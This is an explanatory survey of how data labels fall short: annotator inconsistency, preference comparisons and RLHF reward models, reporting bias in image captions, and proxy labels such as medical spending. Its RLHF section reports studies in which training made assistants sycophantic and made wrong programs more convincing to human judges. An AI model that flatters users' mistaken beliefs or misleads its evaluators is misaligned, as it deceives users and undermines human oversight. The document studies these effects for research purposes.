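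Missing labels can also look like disagreement. In *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (2026), one annotator labelled the main emotion in only 184 of 1,677 passages. Comparing annotators only on the passages this person labelled raised the agreement scores about fivefold. Those passages were also easier, since the other two annotators agreed on them more often than usual.

### Asking the same person again

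Weber-Genzel and colleagues report that in the second round of VariErr, the dataset that Chew and colleagues analysed, annotators stood by 88.6% of their own labels and explanations. Removing the rest raised agreement from 0.35 to 0.50, where 1 is perfect agreement. Mistakes therefore accounted for some of the disagreement, but a good deal remained. The annotators could see one another's explanations while judging, which may have persuaded some to drop reasonable labels.

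A simpler test is to ask the same annotators the same question again. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025) had 16 crowdworkers label 50 items in each of four tasks, then label them again two weeks later. Earlier annotators had disagreed on these items.

| Task | Two people gave the same label | One person gave the same label twice |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | 68.3% | 74.4% |
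| Sentiment | 63.6% | 69.2% |
| Natural language inference | 58.6% | 72.6% |
| Whether a word refers to something | 76.2% | 80.5% |
| All four | 66.7% | 74.2% |

Two annotators disagreed with each other 33.3% of the time, and one annotator disagreed with their own earlier answer 25.8% of the time. These rates would be equal if annotators differed only from moment to moment, so such variation could account for roughly three-quarters of the disagreement between people. The gap between the rates was widest for inference, which researchers often treat as more objective than judging offence. People who remembered their first answers would have looked more consistent than they were, although the two-week wait between answers should have limited this.

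Whether annotators agree more with their own earlier scores than with each other varies with the task. In *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022), six annotators scored some images again after five months. Their new scores correlated at 0.788 with their own earlier ones, compared with about 0.67 between annotators. *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* found the opposite pattern when two annotators rescored 250 texts for subjectivity. Their new scores correlated at 0.678 with each other, which was higher than either annotator's correlation with their own first scores. Many of these texts had received very different scores the first time, and such gaps tend to narrow on a second attempt because they are partly due to chance.

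Someone who finds two readings of a sentence reasonable may choose one today and the other in two weeks, so a changed answer isn't necessarily careless. Abercrombie and colleagues proposed that annotators have different perspectives if they disagree with each other but each repeats their own answers, and that if their own answers also change, the item is ambiguous or difficult, or they are labelling badly. To test this, two researchers classified items as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward, but their classifications did not significantly match the pattern of agreement. The two researchers also struggled to agree with each other. Their kappa was 0.47 for inference, 0.26 for offence, 0.11 for sentiment and 0.02 for whether a word refers to something.

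## Comparison labels used to train chat assistants

Most of the labels described so far apply to one item at a time, but developers also collect comparison labels to train chat assistants. An annotator reads a prompt and two possible answers, A and B, and picks the better one. The label holds at most one bit of information, and it doesn't show how good either answer is, since both could be excellent or both terrible.

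### From a choice to a score

No set of comparisons can cover every answer an assistant might give. Developers therefore use the comparisons to train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score. The usual link between scores and choices is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the two scores. Equal scores give A a 50% chance of being chosen, a lead of 1 gives it 73%, and a lead of 3 gives it 95%. Training adjusts the network to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible under the formula. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding 10 to both doesn't change the probabilities.

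The developer then trains the assistant to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) gives a formula for the ideal result. If the original assistant gives answer y with probability p₀(y), the trained one gives it with a probability proportional to p₀(y) · e^(βr(y)), where r(y) is the answer's score and β measures how hard the developer pushes for high scores. A popular shortcut, direct preference optimisation (DPO), uses the same formula but fits the assistant to the comparisons without a separate reward model.

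### What one choice leaves out

A comparison label omits at least five things:

- How much better the chosen answer was. As Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, point out, nearly everyone will choose an answer without a spelling mistake over the same answer with one, and nearly everyone will choose sound medical advice over dangerous advice. The labels look the same.
- Why the annotator chose it.
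- Who the annotator was. Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff quote a warning from the researchers who used 40 contractors to align a GPT-3 model, that these people were "clearly not representative of the full spectrum of people" the model would affect.
- What neither answer contained. If both answers recommend hotels, the choice can't reveal that the user would rather camp.
- What the annotator couldn't check. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), people's error rate in judging programs rose from 31.3% to 45.7% after RLHF, because the training had made wrong programs more convincing.

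When comparison labels leave out both how strong a preference is and who holds it, they can reverse which answer ranks higher. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a hypothetical chatbot that advises American students on applying to college. Most of its users have well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps students with low incomes, but the information is very valuable to the other users.

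Suppose that 60% of users find answer A, which omits the grant, better by 1 unit, and 40% find answer B, which explains it, better by 5. If everyone picks the answer that is better for them, the formula fits their choices when

r_A − r_B = ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41

so A gets the higher score. But the average benefit of A over B is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 5 = −1.4, which means that B is better by 1.4 units. If B were better by 500 units for the 40%, the labels and the fitted scores would be exactly the same.

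Training then widens the gap. If the original assistant gave the two answers equally often, the trained one gives A 60% of the time when β is 1, 88% when β is 5 and 98% when β is 10, at which point the students who need the grant hardly ever hear about it.

### The theory of hidden context

Siththaranjan and colleagues generalized this problem in 2023 using the idea of hidden context, which is anything that affects annotators' choices but isn't given to the reward model, such as an annotator's income, instructions or mood. With unlimited comparisons between randomly paired answers, the fitted scores rank answers by a voting rule called the Borda count, which is the average share of people who would choose an answer over each alternative.

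The ranking learned from comparisons still matches the ranking by average benefit if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to each answer independently. The Pell Grant example breaks that condition because a student's income matters far more for one answer than for the other. Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that when context is hidden, no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit, no matter how many comparisons it uses.

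Average benefit may not be the right goal, though, because it gives extra weight to people with the most extreme preferences, and the same paper warns that catering to them could be dangerous. A developer who understands this tradeoff might reasonably prefer a voting rule.

The training method also matters. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) study how far a trained assistant's average benefit to users can fall short of the best achievable, a gap they call distortion. One method that learns from comparisons has the best possible guarantee on distortion. The standard method does worse, and its distortion has no upper limit if the compared pairs aren't drawn independently from one distribution.

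Siththaranjan and colleagues studied hidden context using HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset. Annotators chose the more helpful answer in half of its comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. The researchers trained reward models on each half and on both together, then used them to score pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, which try to trick an assistant into giving harmful answers.

| Comparisons used for training | Harmful answer scored higher than safe one | Match with annotators on helpfulness |
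|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, with cautious scoring | 13.4% | 66.2% |

In the last row, the model predicted a range of possible scores for each answer, and the team used one from the very bottom of the range. An answer that some annotators would strongly reject then scores badly even if its average score is high. In this dataset the team could also have trained on each half separately, because it knew which instruction applied to each comparison. The cautious method is more useful when nobody recorded the context.

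### When annotators choose different answers

Annotators disagree about chat answers for many of the same reasons they disagree about toxic comments. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined two datasets with several annotators per pair of answers. After setting aside pairs where every annotator had only a slight preference or none, they found opposing preferences in 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2. The public version of HelpSteer2 left out the most disputed pairs.

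The researchers sorted samples of these disputes into ten causes, several of which could apply to one pair. Length was a cause of 38% of the disputes in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. Unclear prompts were a cause of about a fifth in each. Errors in an answer were a cause of only 14% and 24%, so most of the disputes weren't about which answer was correct.

Reward models mostly failed to reflect the disputes. One model, trained on HelpSteer2's combined ratings, predicted an average gap of 1.57 points between two answers when annotators agreed on the better one. It still predicted a gap of 1.34 when some annotators significantly preferred one answer and others significantly preferred the other. Training on every annotator's choice instead of the majority's made ordinary reward models predict weaker preferences for all pairs, but they still didn't separate disputed pairs from agreed ones. Zhang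 and colleagues got better results from a model that predicted a range of scores, which raised the AUC for spotting disputed pairs by 0.16.

### Habits learned from comparisons

The label doesn't record why an answer was chosen, so a reward model can learn from any feature that tends to go with the chosen answer. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, looked for such features in seven datasets. They trained a small neural network to find recurring differences between paired answers, had a language model describe each difference, and estimated how much it affected an answer's chance of being chosen, with length held constant.

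On LMArena, a website where visitors compare chatbots, headings, lists and bold type raised an answer's chance of winning by 19 percentage points, and refusing the request lowered it by 31 points. In the HH-RLHF dataset, expressing uncertainty or deflecting the question lowered it by 14 points, so training on it could teach an assistant to sound sure of itself. Flippant jokes helped on LMArena and Reddit but hurt in HH-RLHF, so a developer who mixes these datasets may be training on contradictory signals.

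These are associations, and the obvious explanation for them can be wrong. In the Community Alignment dataset, answers that mentioned environmental sustainability were 34 points less likely to be chosen, although 75% of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-wing. When the researchers read the examples, they found that the mentions of sustainability were usually irrelevant. A reward model could still learn to penalize such mentions in answers where they are relevant.

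Movva and colleagues then reversed up to 1,000 LMArena labels where people had picked an unsafe answer over a refusal. A reward model trained on the edited labels chose correctly in 46.2% of safety tests, up from 8.9%, while its other scores barely changed. Guessing would score 25% on the safety tests. The edit is defensible for safety, but the reversed labels now record the researchers' judgement instead of users' preferences. The same reversal moved 16 of 30 chatbots by at least 50 points in an LMArena-style ranking, enough to give one of two evenly matched chatbots a 57% chance of winning.

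A more direct test changes one feature of an answer and keeps the rest the same. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite answers to make them longer, more list-like, heavier in jargon, more flattering or vaguer. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the researchers compared the majority choice with those of four reward models and three language models acting as judges. The models favoured the list version 89.5% of the time and the longer version 60.1% of the time. People mostly preferred the lists too, but overall the models disagreed with the human majority 39.4% of the time.

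Part of that figure is unavoidable, because a panel of three will pick the less popular version 35% of the time when readers split 60 to 40. But panel noise doesn't easily explain the pattern across features. People were slightly less likely to choose an answer with more of an exaggerated feature (an average correlation of −0.12), while a reward model was more likely to choose it (+0.36). The training labels had a fairly mild tilt toward these features. When only one answer contained jargon, for example, annotators had chosen it 54.4% of the time. The rate of conflict fell from 39.4% to 32.5% with added training pairs in which the exaggerated version loses.

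Agreeing with a user's false belief is a narrower form of flattery called sycophancy. For each prompt in a set containing mistaken beliefs, Shapira and colleagues generated 64 answers that agreed with the belief and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on about 30–40% of the prompts. The researchers then had an assistant write several answers per prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of answers per prompt increased, the highest-scoring answer was sycophantic more often on the prompts where agreeing answers had the higher average score, and less often on the rest.

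Annotators may favour answers that agree with the user because agreement seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues therefore expect more sycophancy when the person who wrote the prompt also chooses the answer, though they haven't tested this. They propose subtracting a penalty from the scores of answers that agree with the user, which requires a reliable way to detect agreement.

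Correcting one habit can strengthen another. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) identifies flattery and expressed confidence as the most likely replacements when a developer penalises length. It also cites experiments in which two corrections for length more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people wanted a longer answer.

### What more comparisons would fix

As with other labels, collecting more comparisons averages out careless choices, but it doesn't reveal how strong a preference is. Whitfill and Slocum prove this with an example of two developers who agree on the better answer to every prompt but disagree about which prompts matter most. The two would produce identical labels, so no algorithm could use those labels to give each developer the assistant they want. Trade-offs between prompts also occur in practice. In one of Whitfill and Slocum's DPO runs, the fit improved overall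 but got worse on 27% of the prompts they tracked.

| Problem | Effect of more comparisons | What else would help |
|---|---|---|
| Careless choices | They average out | Attention checks |
| Unrepresentative annotators | None if the new ones come from the same group | Wider recruitment |
| Unknown strength | None | Ratings or prices |
| Unknown reasons | Some, if length and other features vary separately from quality | Rewritten pairs, stated reasons |
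| Options that neither answer offered | None unless the answers become more varied | Prompting for different answers |
| Faults the annotator can't see | None if everyone has the same blind spot | Tests, tools, more time |

Shapira and colleagues assume unlimited data in their analysis of sycophancy, so in their theory the bias towards agreeing with users comes from annotators' preferences, not a shortage of labels.

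The variety of answers depends on how developers generate them. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduced the Community Alignment dataset because standard collection methods can't capture some preferences. Its makers prompted one model to give four answers that reflected diverse values. An earlier dataset, PRISM, sampled answers from 21 models. Movva and colleagues found that PRISM's answers, despite coming from more models, differed mainly in style, tone and willingness to engage, while Community Alignment's differed more in content.

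### Labels that record strength and identity

Whitfill and Slocum asked five annotators how much they would pay to replace one of two answers with the other, and collected more than 25,000 prices. The annotators reported that this took 6–10% longer than only choosing the better answer. In one experiment, two assistants differed on only three prompts, so annotators could price each difference and then say which assistant they preferred overall. Training on prices favoured the preferred assistant in 90.3% of 401 cases, while training on comparisons did so in 83.3%. However, some annotators may have chosen their preferred assistant by adding up the prices they had already given.

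In full training, the method with prices predicted which answer people had chosen 51.6% of the time, about the same as the 51.1% without prices. When each pair was weighted by its price, the figures were 56.7% and 52.8%, so prices helped mainly on the pairs that annotators cared about most.

Nobody actually paid, and prices don't fully solve the Pell Grant problem. Whitfill and Slocum divide each annotator's prices by that person's typical spread to make them comparable across people. The scaled prices still show that a student cares more about grants than about spelling, but not that she has more at stake than other users in general.

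Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, instead asked 1,095 people in the US and Germany to rate answers to prompts about gender, and trained seven models on the ratings. Training on five-point ratings reduced toxicity by 0.242 on the study's scale, 22% more than the 0.198 from yes-or-no versions of the same ratings. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than taking a majority vote, which reduced it by 0.158.

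These comparisons also changed the amount of training data, because the yes-or-no version dropped all neutral ratings and keeping every rating gave the model several examples per answer. Averaging, which achieved 0.229, is a fairer comparison with majority voting because both leave one rating per answer. So the advantage probably doesn't come only from having more data. But the outcome was lower toxicity as scored by another language model, which isn't the same as a closer match to what the raters wanted.

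Ali and colleagues also trained separate models on different groups' ratings. Men had rated the answers 18% less toxic than women had, and models trained on women's ratings were less toxic by about 3.5 percentage points. People within each group still disagreed a good deal, and data on individuals can capture some of that disagreement. In Community Alignment, Movva and colleagues estimated that 18% of annotators preferred paragraphs to lists, against the general trend. Learning this one preference for each annotator from 16 of their conversations improved predictions of their other choices by only about 1%.

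### Reasons and rubrics

Developers can also ask annotators for reasons. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* proposes asking annotators which example they prefer and which features made it preferable. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), annotators compare clips of movement around obstacles and record reasons for their choices, and the reward model learns to predict both the choices and the reasons. Developers of chat assistants could use the same kind of label to learn whether annotators preferred an answer for its accuracy or its length.

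The reasons annotators give for their choices are incomplete. Across 5,000 comparisons, Movva and colleagues found that 60.4% of annotators' written explanations matched at least one feature their method had found in that pair, compared with 33.3% for randomly chosen features. Some of the mismatches may be failures of the method, but people also struggle to describe why they chose something.

Rubrics set out the reasons for a judgement in advance. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) replaces the reward model's single judgement with a checklist for each prompt. For a question about painkillers, the list might require the answer to give the maximum dose and mention liver disease. This makes the criteria visible, but an answer gets no credit for anything missing from the list. *C2* (2026) criticises most earlier work for assuming that rubrics are correct. It uses ordinary comparisons to generate rubrics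 and trains a second model to reject unreliable ones.

Rubrics can also bring back the bias toward longer answers. *Reward Bias Substitution* reports a case in which 90.2% of the rubric weight went to criteria that rewarded including something. The assistant could satisfy these criteria by adding text, and its answers grew longer during training.

### Are comparisons more consistent than ratings?

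Developers have usually preferred comparisons because they are quick and because people find it hard to put a number on quality. Comparing two answers also removes an annotator's stable tendency to rate generously or harshly, because that tendency shifts both ratings equally. This tendency is one of the error terms that Chew and colleagues separated.

The evidence that people agree more when comparing answers than when rating them is weak. Zhang and colleagues report agreement (kappa) of 0.268 for MultiPref, where annotators compared answers directly, and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, where they rated each answer from 1 to 5 and the researchers took the difference. Agreement was lower for the direct comparisons, contrary to the usual argument, but the datasets had different prompts and annotators, so the format may not be the cause. Ali and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which five-point ratings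 were about as reliable as comparisons and easier for a reward model to learn from.

HelpSteer2's format also keeps the main advantage of comparisons. When the same person rates both answers, subtracting one rating from the other cancels out how generously that person rates and still gives a rough measure of how strongly they prefer one answer. The measure is rough because a gap of two points needn't mean twice the benefit of a gap of one, and many people avoid the ends of a scale. But rating the answers adds little work for an annotator who has already read both.

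## What written descriptions leave out

A caption can hold far more than a category can, because the annotator doesn't have to choose from a list, but it still omits most of what a photograph shows. *A Glance Is All You Need* (2026), a paper on detailed captioning, gives the example "a cat sitting on a table near a lamp". The caption is correct, but it leaves out the cat's markings, the lamp's ceramic base, the grain of the table and a spiral-bound notebook.

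Vision-language models learn largely from pictures paired with words, so captions serve as their labels. Ordinary text serves a similar purpose for language models, because a model trained only on text can learn about bananas only from sentences that mention them.

When people write, they mention what is unusual or relevant and omit what any reader would assume. This causes reporting bias, a mismatch between how often people write about something and how often it occurs.

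### The colour of bananas

Most people agree that bananas are typically yellow. But in Google's corpus of scanned books, "green banana" is 332% more frequent than "yellow banana", as Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021) report in *The World of an Octopus*. That makes it about 4.3 times as common. The figure combines two ratios:

T = W × M

Here T is the ratio of "green banana" to "yellow banana" in the text, W is the ratio of green to yellow among the bananas people write about, and M is how many times more often writers name the colour of a green banana than of a yellow one. If people write about one green banana for every ten yellow ones, W is 0.1 and M must be about 43.

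Someone who had only the books couldn't work this out, because the books would give the same count if green bananas outnumbered yellow ones by 4.3 to 1 and writers were equally likely to mention the colour of either. Measuring reporting bias therefore requires a second source of information about the world, and researchers have found several.

### Crash statistics, object labels and colour ratings

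In *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, Gordon and Van Durme (2013) compared phrase counts from about a trillion words of web text with facts that everyone knows. "Murdered" appeared 2.8 million times and "breathed" 0.7 million times. Phrases such as "her eyes" were about 390 times as common as the same phrases with "spleen". For travel, they had accident statistics:

| | US crashes in 2006 | Mentions in the text | Mentions per crash |
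|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4,341,688 | 1,748,832 | 0.4 |
| Motorcycle | 101,474 | 269,158 | 2.7 |
| Plane | 83 | 603,933 | 7,276 |

The text covers more than one country and one year, so the last column is useful only for comparing the rows.

Part of the explanation comes from the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that speakers give as much information as the listener needs and no more. Gordon and Van Durme add that people write about what matters to them, even when it isn't surprising. A report on a forest fire will list the homes destroyed but not the chipmunks killed. People may leave out even unusual facts if they are trivial, such as a scratch on somebody's arm.

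In *Seeing through the Human Reporting Bias*, Misra, Zitnick and colleagues (2015) used COCO's photographs, which have both captions and object labels, to check how often the captions mentioned the labelled objects. Among 73 kinds of object, the most neglected appeared in captions only about half as often as in the photographs. Relabelling has shown that the labels also miss some objects.

They then built a classifier that separates what is in an image from what people would mention:

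P(mentioned) = P(visible) × P(mentioned if visible) + P(not visible) × P(mentioned if not visible)

For a photograph of ripe bananas, the classifier might estimate a 0.95 probability that yellow is visible and a 0.1 probability that the caption mentions yellow if it is visible. If captions never mention absent colours, the probability that "yellow" appears in the caption is 0.95 × 0.1, or 0.095. An ordinary classifier trained on captions learns only this combined probability, so it treats yellow as probably absent.

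Misra and colleagues trained both kinds of classifier on captions alone and tested them against the object labels. The ordinary classifier had a mean average precision of 63.7 and the new one 66.8. A classifier trained on the object labels reached 76.3, so separating the two questions closed about a quarter of the gap between the ordinary classifier and the one trained on labels.

Paik and colleagues asked crowdworkers how often each of 521 objects appears in each of 11 colours. In Google Books, objects with one typical colour came with a colour word 5.6% of the time, compared with 20.3% for objects that can be any colour, such as shirts and cars. Language models' colour predictions correlated with people's ratings at 0.40 to 0.43 on average, depending on the type of object, and with the word counts from Google Books at 0.63. The models had therefore learned how people write about the colours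 of objects better than they had learned the colours themselves.

Training on images as well as text helped. Paik and colleagues trained a small classifier on top of each model, using 311 of the objects, and tested it on others. The correlation with people's ratings was 0.64 for CLIP, which had learned from both images and text, and 0.55 for the best text-only model. All of these models are small and old by current standards.

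### Position, number, absence and time

In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) used Grice's principles to predict that captions would seldom state where objects are, how many there are, what is absent, or what happens before or after. People don't write "there are no parrots" under a picture of a cat and a dog. "Left of" is awkward because it could mean the viewer's left or the cat's.

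The team searched for keywords in LAION, a collection of about two billion web images with accompanying text. They then read 100 matches for each kind of information to estimate how many actually gave it, since the "under" in "jeans under $25" doesn't describe position. They also tested models on multiple-choice questions about each kind of information, all of which human experts answered correctly.

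| What the test asks about | LAION captions that state it | Guessing | OpenCLIP, five sizes | OpenAI's o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 0.1% | 25% | 26–31% | 98% |
| Number | 1.7% | 11% | 43–64% | 88% |
| Absence | 0.1% | 25% | 12–13% | 65% |
| Before or after | 0.2% | 50% | 52–59% | 97% |

OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP trained only on LAION, did best on number, the most common of the four. But the counting test also used LAION images, which may have raised its score.

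The percentages in the second column depend on the keywords. For position, the team searched only for "on top of", "under", "left of" and "right of". Even 0.1% of two billion captions is still two million. Kamath and colleagues reply that the word "black" alone appears in 3.2% of LAION captions and is easier to learn, because black looks much the same on shoes and on a horse, while a scene "before a game" looks nothing like one "before an exam".

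OpenCLIP did worse than guessing on questions about absence because it ignored the word "not". Three of the four options denied something visible, so they would have been accurate descriptions without the "not". *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues, 2025) reports the same behaviour. On one set of photographs, CLIP chose the right caption 82% of the time when that caption described what the image contained and 3% of the time when it described what the image lacked.

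Models that answer in words do better, as o1's scores show. By 2024 the best had nearly solved the simple tests of position and time, but models still struggled with harder ones. In *Limits of Spatial Imagery Reasoning in Frontier LLM Models* (2026), GPT-5.2 scored 50% on a task that requires mental imagery, compared with about 79% for people.

To test how models handle absence, Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025) built *NegVQA* by negating existing questions about images, so that "Who wrote this book?" became "Who did not write this book?" Each question had two answer options. The best of 20 models fell from 92.2% accuracy on the original questions to 72.7% on the negated ones. People scored 89%, and most of their errors were on questions that needed specialist knowledge.

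Models also still struggle to count when the number is unexpected. Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026), in *CounterCount*, edited images to give a rabbit four ears or a car six wheels. Sixteen models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, averaged 91.6% on the ordinary images and 49.5% on the edited ones. In 77% of their errors on edited images, they gave the usual number. People scored 97.5% on the edited images, though that figure is based on the majority answer of 25 viewers and so doesn't reflect individual mistakes.

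The team had switched off the models' extended reasoning. Switching it on for four of them raised accuracy on the edited images by only 3.8 points. Telling models that some images had unrealistic counts raised accuracy by 4.3 points across all 16.

### Does scale close the gap?

Kamath and colleagues trace these weaknesses to habits of communication, which don't change when a dataset grows. Across the 32 OpenCLIP models they tested, neither larger models nor more training data improved the results for position or time, and the error rate for absence stayed at about 87%. Counting improved, but if the observed trend continued, matching people would take several orders of magnitude more compute. Alhamoud and colleagues also found no improvement on negation between models with 86 million and 632 million parameters.

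Both results come from models that learn by matching pictures to captions, and these models may be an unusually hard case. The words "cat" and "dog" are usually enough to pick out the right picture, so such a model can find it without using "left of", even when the caption includes it. Greater size sometimes helps models that answer in words. The 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5 scored 61.7% on position, compared with 37.6% for the 7-billion version, but its other three scores were similar or lower. In *CounterCount*, larger models handled edited images better in every open model family except Gemma 3.

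Some model families got worse at negated questions as model size increased, then got better. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a model that ignores "not" answers the original question instead, so it gives more wrong answers as it gets better at that question, until it is capable enough to handle the negation.

The claim in Kamath and colleagues' title therefore holds for OpenCLIP at the sizes they tested, but is less certain for other models. OpenAI doesn't publish o1's training data, so outsiders can't tell whether its high scores came from scale or from examples collected to teach these skills.

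### Do detailed captions close it?

Annotators will supply the missing information if asked. Kamath and colleagues had crowdworkers caption the same 100 photographs under four sets of instructions, three of them adapted from existing datasets. The table gives the percentage of captions that contained each kind of information.

| Instructions | Position | Number | Absence | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
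| COCO (no request for any of the four) | 8 | 23 | 2 | 2 |
| LLaVA-1.5 (asks for positions and counts) | 17 | 38 | 3 | 0 |
| PixMo (asks for positions and counts) | 21 | 43 | 12 | 1 |
| New instructions (ask for all four) | 14 | 39 | 52 | 44 |

Because the photographs were the same, the instructions probably caused the differences. Asking only for longer captions was less effective. When the team kept COCO's instructions but required at least 50 words instead of 8, the shares of captions mentioning position and number roughly doubled, but none of the 50 captions mentioned absence or time.

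Even long image descriptions can omit spatial information. According to *Long Story Short* (2025), people wrote the captions in DOCCI to distinguish similar images, and produced those in Localized Narratives by describing a picture aloud while pointing at it. In *SpaRE*, Ogezi and Shi (2025) combined these two datasets with PixMo-Cap, whose captions average 196 words. They used a small language model to filter out about 65% of the 1.6 million descriptions because they lacked explicit spatial information. *DetailMaster* (2025) reports that DOCCI and Localized Narratives captions omit 93% of positions and 68% of relationships. These percentages are measured against the project's own list of details, and a longer list would make any caption look less complete.

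In *CaptionQA*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured how much of an image's content a caption preserves. They had models describe 657 images, then had a separate language model answer about 50 questions per image from the description alone. Scores rose by 33.8 points between very short captions (21 words on average) and detailed ones (317 words), but by only another 0.35 points when captions grew to 471 words.

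Even then, the strongest commercial models scored between 9.2 and 16.4 points lower when the questions had to be answered from their captions instead of the images. Some of that loss may be due to the model that read the captions. The gap also varied by subject: for GPT-5, it was 5 points on shopping pages and 14 on scenes for robots, where position and activity matter more.

Giving the captioning models a list of things to cover lowered their scores by about 11 points on average. The models tended to fill in the list like a form, with little detail under each heading. Instructions that work for human annotators may therefore need changing for models.

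### From counting captions to finding causes

Corpus studies can show that captions rarely mention absence, and benchmarks can show that models handle it badly, but together they don't prove that the gap in the captions causes the models' failures. A skill might be rare in captions and also hard for a particular kind of model to learn for other reasons. The most direct test, which Kamath and colleagues lacked the resources to run, would be to train identical models from scratch on the same images, changing only what the captions mention.

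They ran a smaller test instead, giving LLaVA-1.5 about 26,000 further training examples. When 39% of the examples involved counting, its counting score rose from 49.8% to 54.4%. The same number of ordinary examples raised it to 50.7%. On a test of 507 images, the difference between 54.4% and 50.7% is about 19 answers. The added counting examples came from an existing set of questions, so the experiment didn't test captions written under the new instructions.

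Ogezi and Shi found a much larger effect. They turned the detailed captions that passed their filter into 3.4 million questions and answers about position, and trained a small Qwen2-VL model on them. Its score rose from 44.6% to 93.4% on the position test that Kamath and colleagues also used, and from 58.6% to 63.5% on a test with more varied everyday scenes. But the model practised answering questions, not just reading descriptions. Without a comparison model trained on other questions, it isn't clear how much of the gain came from that practice and how much from the information about position.

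Reporting bias explains the *CounterCount* results less well. Writers mention unusual things disproportionately often, so a model that copied them might overestimate how common four-eared rabbits are, whereas these models defaulted to two ears. Replacing a name such as "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost no difference, so Alzahrani and colleagues concluded that the default comes from recognising the subject in the image. Since nearly every photograph of a rabbit shows two ears, a model could learn that default without any captions.

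### Models that learn from raw text and images

Labels matter somewhat less for large models, which learn mostly from raw text and images. No processing can recover from a caption what it leaves out, but CLIP's better knowledge of colour suggests that models can learn from the image itself.

Text also reveals more than its writers set out to report. Gordon and Van Durme point out that "Both my legs hurt" implies that people normally have two legs, and that "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses often break. A model that learns from enough sentences like these can pick up facts that people rarely state.

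Even raw text contains only what people chose to write for readers who shared their knowledge of the world. Language models are sensitive to those choices. *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference* (2025) found that models judging whether one statement follows from another made more mistakes when word frequencies favoured the wrong answer.

Developers can replace web captions with ones written by a model. In *Synthetic Captions for Open-Vocabulary Zero-Shot Segmentation* (2025), such captions named about 20 times as many of the relevant concepts as the originals. But they also introduce the model's errors. GPT-4 wrote much of LLaVA-1.5's training text, and Kamath and colleagues found that many of the statements in that text about position and number were false, such as "left of" for something on the right.

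The labels used to test these models have faults too. Alhamoud and colleagues built some of their captions about missing objects from existing object labels, so an object that the original annotators overlooked could make a false caption count as correct. In *CaptionQA*, GPT-5 helped write the questions, and a question skipped human review only if GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both chose the listed answer. GPT-5's score of about 98% when it could see the images therefore partly reflects its role in making the answer key.

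## Recorded outcomes used as labels in deployed systems

Captions and comparison labels come from people who were asked to provide them. Hospitals, courts and welfare agencies use systems that learn instead from records that were not created as labels. Developers take an existing database column, such as medical bills or arrests, and train a model to predict it. These proxy labels are cheap and plentiful, but as with the mushroom labels, measuring agreement would not reveal their faults.

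Google's *Datasets*, a guide for developers, contrasts proxy labels with direct labels, which record exactly what the model should predict. A shop that wants to send helmet coupons to bicycle owners but has no list of them could use a record of who recently bought a bicycle. The guide calls this a relatively good proxy, though some people buy bicycles as gifts. But a proxy that is good on average can still be bad for one group. If most grandparents in the database bought bicycles for their grandchildren, the label will be wrong for grandparents much more often than for students.

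### How a perfect prediction gives the wrong ranking

Write μᵢ for what a person actually needs and yᵢ for the recorded figure that serves as the label:

yᵢ = μᵢ + b_g + εᵢ

Here b_g is the average error for the group that person i belongs to, and εᵢ is the remaining individual error. If b_g is the same for every group, it doesn't affect the ranking, but if it differs between groups, even a model that predicts yᵢ perfectly will rank some people wrongly.

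Ada, Beth and Carla are three invented patients. Ada and Beth are equally sick, and Carla is less sick than either of them. Beth gets less of the care she needs than Ada does because she works shifts and lives two bus rides from the clinic.

| Patient | Care needed | Spending recorded | Rank by spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | $10,000 | $10,000 | 1 |
| Carla | $8,000 | $8,000 | 2 |
| Beth | $10,000 | $7,000 | 3 |

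If a support programme has two places, a model that predicts spending to the dollar will give them to Ada and Carla. The developer's tests won't show a problem, because they also use spending as the right answer. Adding more patients to the data won't help either if people in Beth's position keep getting less care.

### Spending as a label for medical need

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found this kind of error in widely used commercial software. Many US health systems run care-management programmes, which give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. The programmes are expensive, so health systems use algorithms to choose patients. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year.

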